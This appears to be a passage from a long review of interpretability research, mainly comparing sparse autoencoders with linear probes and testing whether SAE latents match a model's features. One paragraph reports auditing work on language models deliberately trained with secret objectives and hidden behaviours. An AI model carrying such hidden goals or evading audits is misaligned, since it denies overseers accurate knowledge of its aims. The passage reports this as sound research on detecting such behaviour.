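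The proofs based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but this poor one does not refute the coset account. Somebody has to turn an informal explanation into exact bounds, and the guarantee may be poor only because that step was done badly. Wu and colleagues admit that their bounds may have been too pessimistic.

Later theory supports part of the unified account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation and a simple form of weight matrix that Wu and colleagues had also observed. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives the same form for a related task and describes it as essentially equivalent to their main claim. He and colleagues' theorem assumes that neurons square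 their inputs instead of applying a ReLU and that the network trains on every possible pair. It also does not require the vectors in the weights to form a finite set of corners, the part of the unified account that produces cosets.

Both original papers had passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) uses the dispute to argue for shared guidelines for checking such claims, since the two accounts were hard to compare until a third team put them in the same framework.

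### Is this case special?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks that either only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

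The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average they could label each circuit's neurons with logic gates in 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each one. To count as a match, swapping the neurons' activations between runs had to have exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. This test is stricter, but 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the neurons passed it, including at least one for each algorithm.

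Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. These networks have only four distinct inputs, apart from noise, so a circuit can match the full network unusually easily. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

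In language models, researchers can't list every explanation, but they can test every part of a small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To reach the answer, Scar, a model has to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The models then favored the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

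Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, 4, 8 or 7 neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model's confidence in the right answer had been lower, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the data. So even if 12 neurons together change the answer, some of them may be unnecessary. But two sufficient subsets are not necessarily two mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up and any subset with a large enough total effect would change the answer.

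Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a wrong interpretation can pass the usual checks. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a smaller model reduced the model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the 12 neurons had similar effects on reworded and new questions. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

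Whole circuits in language models can differ too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two that complete the name in indirect object identification (IOI) sentences perfectly but share only 4.1% of their connections.

### Can both explanations be true?

One reply is that different explanations need not compete. Méloux and colleagues note that explanations can serve different purposes or describe a system at different levels of detail. They add that some philosophers require only that an explanation help people predict or control the system. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different terms but make identical predictions.

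This reply works for much of the permutation dispute. The neurons' weights are both built from matrix entries and constant on cosets, so those two descriptions are compatible. "The hidden layer obtains the matrix of xy from the matrices of x and y" may also be a fair summary of what the layer achieves, but it describes less well how the layer does it, because the neurons compare heights and rule out answers.

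The reply does not resolve the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level of detail fixed. Their explanations still differ about which gates the same network computes, or which neurons compute them. For circuits in language models, there is a different defence: Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that different connections can share one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* tested this defence only on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Circuits found with different reasonable settings agreed hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they were not interchangeable.

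The algorithm a network uses matters if people will run it on untested inputs. With permutations, researchers can check all 14,400 inputs, so two algorithms that are right on all of them give the same answers. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if training has found different algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that networks that differed only in their random starting point often learned different representations. The open problems listed in *Math for AI safety* include which solution training finds.

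## Why did sparse autoencoders lose to simpler methods on practical tasks?

Practical tasks with known right answers let researchers check whether an interpretability method helps. By early 2025, researchers had tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then one of the field's most popular tools, on such tasks. SAEs lost to simpler methods at detecting concepts in text, steering models and removing knowledge from them. Later work has narrowed the gap in steering and reversed a result on removing knowledge.

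Researchers had a good reason to expect SAEs to help with detection. Suppose a company wants to flag harmful requests to a chatbot, and the harmful examples it has collected are also shorter than the harmless ones. A linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can easily learn length along with harm and then misjudge long harmful requests. An SAE's latents should each represent one concept, such as violence or profanity. A classifier limited to a few latents should pick the most relevant ones and have little room for accidental patterns such as length. It might do slightly worse than the probe on requests similar to its training examples, but it should do better on unfamiliar ones.

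### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this prediction in a research update that March. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open models, on 4,046 requests for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The OOD requests came from different collections and disguised harmful intent in different ways. The in-distribution and OOD sets both included harmless requests that looked harmful.

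The team measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

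The team used k-sparse probing, which restricts a classifier to a few latents. They compared each latent's average activation on harmful and harmless training examples, kept the k latents with the largest differences, and trained a linear classifier on only those latents' activations. They tried single latents and values of k from 2 to 50.

The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution requests. The best single latent scored lower, though it came close in some cases. Sparse probes with five or more latents were almost perfect on in-distribution requests, but they transferred worse than the linear probe to out-of-distribution ones, although the team had predicted they would transfer better.

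A score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so SAEs could not have won this test by a meaningful margin, but it is informative that they fell behind. The public SAEs had not learned from the model's own conversations, so the team trained them further on these, which improved the sparse probes without closing the gap.

Part of the loss came from the SAE's approximate reconstruction of activations, before any latents were selected. A full linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations had a lower OOD score than one trained on the originals, by 0.048 for the public SAE and 0.039 for the retrained one. On familiar test data the difference was only about 0.002, so the information lost in reconstruction mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

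Smith and colleagues could not say what caused the rest. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a linear probe can combine many weak signals that a few latents do not cover. Or Gemma may have one that the SAE failed to learn.

An SAE did prove useful in the same project, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless set because the harmful examples were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe was therefore trained on data that an SAE had helped to clean, and it would presumably have transferred worse otherwise. The team thought they could probably have found the problem by other means, given more time.

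### Would other tasks suit them better?

That one task may have favoured linear probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The ordinary methods included logistic regression, the kind of linear probe used so far. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents.

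With plenty of clean data, an ordinary probe can learn almost anything an SAE would make easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore focused on four conditions where ordinary probes should struggle.

| Difficulty | How they created it |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples, up to 1,024 |
| Unequal classes | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels corrupted |
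| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test examples, such as translations |

If someone tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score, that probe may have won by luck. To avoid this, the study compared two hypothetical practitioners. The first trains all five ordinary methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test score. The second does the same with SAE probes added to the options. If SAE probes are useful, the second practitioner should get better test scores on average.

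With plentiful data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce data or unequal classes, they chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, again without a meaningful gain. Choosing probes this way requires validation data that resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on mislabeled and shifted data. Logistic regression did better on average in both conditions.

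A latent with a clear meaning can still fail on a shifted task. One such task was to detect the phrase "living room", with test sentences in French. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. Its description was reasonable for English text but too broad. The original hypothesis depended on meaningful latents generalising. Dropping irrelevant latents from the probe cannot fix a relevant latent that fails to generalise, and on this task doing so raised the OOD score by only 0.024.

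Several early wins for SAEs disappeared once the researchers improved the baselines. At first, all the probes read only the activation at the last token of a text. In a sample of 60 datasets, adding an SAE probe that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised the SAE win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes, possibly because they used a single dataset and combined the raw activations across tokens in a way that works poorly.

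A second apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders was finding errors in datasets. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of those labels looked wrong on inspection. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the results differed from 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that logistic regression could expose the same errors.

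The latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

In another dataset, the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, and a latent that responded mainly to punctuation did surprisingly well. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The logistic regression probe was also most active on punctuation when run on general text, suggesting that it had picked up the same cue. SAEs are still more convenient for finding such cues, since researchers can look up existing descriptions of their latents. SAEs can also reveal several cues separately, whereas a linear probe merges them into one score.

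Newer SAE designs had not clearly solved the problem either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Later designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Steering

A latent that is poor at detecting a concept could still be good for steering the model toward it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To steer with an SAE, they added a latent's direction to the model's activations while it responded to an instruction unrelated to the concept.

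Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c). An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets 0. This penalises a method that adds a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge to every sentence but makes the answer unreadable.

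| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, introduced in AxBench, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts one average from another, a method Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment.

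Asking the model to include the concept worked best. This is a demanding baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The linear probe's result is more surprising, since it was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAE. A direction that reliably identifies a concept may not be good for producing it.

Much of the SAE's poor detection score came from how the researchers chose latents. The 500 concepts were automatic descriptions of the SAE's own latents, and such descriptions are often shallow or wrong. Using labelled examples to choose latents raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

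Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Researchers usually describe a latent by the text that activates it, but some latents mainly respond to the model's input, while others mainly affect its output. One latent in Gemma was active on the word "primary". Strengthening it did not make the model write about anything primary, and at high strength the model repeated the word "school", as though completing "primary school". By contrast, strengthening a latent that promotes the word "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

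They proposed measuring how much strengthening a latent promotes the words associated with it. This takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled examples. They then discarded the low-scoring latents and repeated the AxBench test on two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
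| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The SAE scores came much closer to LoRA's, but the filter accounts for only part of the gain. Even without it, Arad and colleagues got higher scores than AxBench had, so other differences in their procedure must also have helped. The filtered averages leave out the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500, so the higher average doesn't help a user who needs one of the discarded concepts.

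Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. They labelled a latent "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a steering strength for each latent separately. On several sites, the SAE then steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but usually still less well than prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that some of the concepts had become easier. But the SAE came close to prompting at introducing the concept, so the better labels did help.

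Other studies suggest that choosing the wrong latents is a large part of the problem. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports higher steering scores from choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. The original AxBench score therefore understates what SAEs can do for a well-chosen concept. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

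### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means removing some of a model's knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested the models only on multiple-choice questions that the original model got right in all 24 orderings of the four answers, since it was unlikely to have guessed those. They selected latents that were often active on hazardous texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and changed the values of these latents whenever they became active.

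Setting a latent to zero had no noticeable effect. In one example, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% confidence. When the latent was set to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with the same confidence. Latents in these SAEs are never negative in normal use, so this intervention did more than remove a concept, and it may have worked by disrupting the model. To check this, Farrell and colleagues pushed the activations in random directions instead. This gave much worse results in Gemma 2 2B, as one would expect if the latents' own directions mattered, but it worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B.

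The competing method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model to distort its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. In Gemma 2 2B, SAEs could remove about as much knowledge as RMU. They damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but appeared to do less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

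*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) reversed this result by changing when the SAE intervenes. The earlier method intervened whenever a biology latent became active, even on a single word in a harmless question. The new method intervenes only if the share of a text's tokens that activate any of the selected latents is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts. It also selects the latents by a different measure of importance.

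The table compares the methods on Gemma 2 2B. Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings that removed the most knowledge while preserving at least 99% of the model's performance on unrelated questions. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right.

| Method | Hazardous questions still answered correctly | Unrelated questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier SAE method | 59.22% | 99.03% |
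| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% |
| SAE with conditional intervention | 29.64% | 99.34% |

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also favours intervening only under certain conditions. The intervention was therefore at least partly responsible for the original failure.

These scores do not show that the task needs an SAE. Much of the gain came from recognising which inputs to act on, and linear probes are good at that. None of the six rival methods in the main comparison used a linear probe to trigger an intervention, so a simpler detector might have done as well. The knowledge also remains in the model's weights, so the method works only when users cannot remove the SAE.

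Muhamed and colleagues found one use that depends on latents having descriptions. They searched the published descriptions for biology, selected 20 latents without using any example texts, and still got better results than RMU. However, they tried several thresholds for intervening and reported the best.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In all of these tasks, the researcher names the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are least useful for such tasks. An SAE's approximation of an activation cannot contain more information than the activation, and there are many other ways to detect or promote a known concept. SAEs are more useful for listing candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for.

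Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of why some news headlines attract more readers than others. Movva's team trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example, that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modeling or prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

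An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work. A "protest" latent that misses half the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still give researchers a hypothesis, which they can test without the SAE by labeling the headlines directly. The living-room latent could have been useful in the same way, even though it failed in French.

Peng and colleagues list other discoveries made with SAEs. Researchers found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, and that people who compared chatbot answers for a training dataset often preferred toxic ones. In protein models, researchers have used latents to identify structures that may make a protein stable at high temperatures. The rhyme planning that Lindsey and colleagues reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku also counts as a discovery, because they found the latent for "rabbit"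 without deciding beforehand to look for it.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most of the evidence, but not the unlearning result, and Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs must fail on known concepts. SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. They revealed the question marks in DeepMind's data and the full stops in ChatGPT's writing, but ordinary probes could also find the full stops.

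Auditing a model for hidden problems raises the same issue. In one exercise, four teams looked for an objective that researchers had secretly trained into a language model. Three teams found it, with SAEs among their techniques. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the exercise, later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, so that researchers can compare auditing techniques on more than one case. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to other tasks.

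### Would a perfect autoencoder have won?

Marks thought that DeepMind's experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and did not test SAEs at all. Even if an SAE broke every activation into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, a classifier based on a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. He thought the hypothesis might have been true and was glad that someone had tested it, but saw little reason to have expected it. Smith and colleagues also said that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

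Artificial data allow a partial test of Marks's point, because the researchers know the true concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared ways of recovering those concepts, using test data from outside the training distribution. When the same kind of classifier was applied to each method's output, SAEs did no better than linear probes and sometimes did worse. The best results came from giving the correct dictionary of concepts to FISTA, a method that works out a sparse description of each input separately. A perfect decomposition can therefore beat a linear probe in at least some settings, and the SAEs failed there because of how they found the concepts. This does not settle the case of harmful requests, since nobody knows whether a language model has a correct dictionary.

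Neel Nanda, a senior member of the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that the experiment was only one of his reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. Attempts to use them for several other practical tasks had failed, including unlearning and other kinds of probing. SAEs also missed concepts, and some of their latents were inactive when they should have been active. The few successes seemed contrived to him or were limited to discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He would have accepted a narrow loss to linear probes, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. His team gave SAE research a lower priority because of the combined evidence.

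Marks's objection to the harmful-request test does not explain the failures in steering and unlearning, so Nanda's argument is stronger than it would be if it relied on that test alone. But the failures were not entirely independent, because several studies used the same family of public SAEs for Gemma 2. The later work on steering and unlearning also found that poor choices of latents or interventions had contributed to the losses.

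Marks accepted much of this evidence and agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. But he argued that researchers who use a linear probe only to classify text, without examining its direction, are not doing interpretability. If an SAE loses to such a probe, he argued, they should lower their expectations of interpretability in general, not just of SAEs.

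Marks thought a fair test would let people use their understanding of the latents. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. They then removed the latents that seemed to represent gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

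## Do sparse autoencoders find a model's real features?

An SAE could perform worse than a linear probe on every practical task and still accurately capture how a model represents concepts. Many researchers hoped that an SAE's latents would match the model's features, meaning the directions the model itself uses. Nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare the latents with, so researchers have tested SAEs on artificial data, where they choose the features themselves, and have run randomisation controls on real models.

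### What training rewards

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into the strengths z of m latents, where m is usually many times n. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the lists e and b. Each column of D is one latent's direction. The function σ makes most of the strengths zero and none of them negative. In the original design it is a ReLU, and training minimises the average of

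L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths times a constant λ. A higher λ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the k highest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the highest across a batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

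The training loss doesn't measure whether an SAE finds the model's features, so the SAE can find them only as a by-product. According to the superposition hypothesis, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions. If so, an SAE limited to a few latents per activation should reconstruct activations much worse when its directions miss the true ones, and good reconstruction would be evidence that it has found the features.

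### A test with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. The SAEs therefore had the right size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

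The team scored reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the data. A perfect reconstruction gets 1, and always guessing the average gets 0. They measured recovery by each true direction's cosine similarity with the closest latent.

In the simpler setting, every feature was active in 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to find them, but the other three SAEs learned different directions. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, there are many ways to approximate an activation using 20 of them.

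In the more realistic setting, the most frequent features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

An SAE can explain much of the variance while recovering few features because each feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active. The feature frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all activity, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could explain more than half of the variance with those 9%, and gain the rest by approximating other features with wrong directions, as in the simpler setting. Missing a feature that appears once in 300,000 samples barely lowers the explained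 variance, even if a researcher is looking for that feature.

The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. But Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, which is artificial data with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 20 active latents, its average similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

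### Partly random SAEs on a real model

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could tell a trained SAE from a partly random one. Researchers had used the same kind of control on saliency maps, but there they randomised the model and here the interpretability method. The team trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and restricted what one part of each could learn:

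- The frozen decoder kept its random latent directions throughout training.
- The soft-frozen decoder could move each direction, but only while its cosine similarity with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder kept its random weights and learned only the thresholds at which latents became active, along with the decoder.

They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on four measures: explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a latent from the texts that activated it most, then had a second run of the model use the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. Sparse probing measured how well the best single latent identified a concept. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latents for one subject with those for another. For example,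 they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that its people speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

The baselines' headline scores are close to those of trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, the baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did well on everything. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents.

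| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on probing but did badly on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would preserve all the other facts. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE scored only 0.527, and a frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. Both scores are so close to 0.5 that the editing test could hardly have shown an advantage for any SAE on that model.

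Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" is too strong a word for the baselines' overall performance. But each comparison used only three training runs, and it is still worrying that a test of whether an SAE has learned anything so often did not detect a difference.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

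The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline but also the least random. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a direction it has learned. A soft-frozen latent could therefore have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. That is about 30 times what chance would give, since two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations here typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

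Korznikov and colleagues calculated a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent could align with a given feature to within the 0.8 limit. That rules out a close match, but a latent may not need one to be useful. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a learned component of 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. With completely frozen directions of the same kind, it was 0.562. The small part that the decoder could learn therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over frozen directions.

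Both versions of the frozen decoder had a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the interpretability test depends on this, so it is not surprising that soft-frozen latents were easy to describe. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for that test. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The study's results on artificial data are evidence against the SAEs themselves, because three of the four designs missed features that the fourth could find. The frozen baselines mainly cast doubt on the metrics. For example, with tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept by chance, so picking the best one favors large dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

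### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and had another language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the descriptions were about as accurate for the randomised versions as for the trained one. In a further control, they gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, and accuracy fell almost to chance.

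The control suggests that a random model's latents reflect the text, much as the probes on random copies of BERT did. Any one passage contains only a few of a language's words, so the input is already sparse, and an SAE may find latents for individual words, which are easy to describe. The trained models differed from the random ones in how abstract their latents were, which the scores do not measure.

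The finding has limits. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought they came partly from how the descriptions were generated. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics are useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparisons with random models.

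### Do two training runs find the same features?

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same data should learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%.

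Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

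Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs did, although TopK had been the best at recovering artificial features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found the disagreement less serious. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and the average latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the SAEs were much smaller and the test used only the decoders. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often, so the team removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the unstable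 latents still did much less damage to the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions. Many of them responded to word fragments or punctuation.

The unstable latents from different runs also covered much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, two people can describe every position on a map with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. If the model has no preferred axes in that region, neither SAE is wrong, but their individual latents there are not the model's features. As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

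The best case for real features is made by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They proved that if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the right sparsity should recover the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with around 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 latents. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, most pairs shared none, and no pair shared more than 15%.

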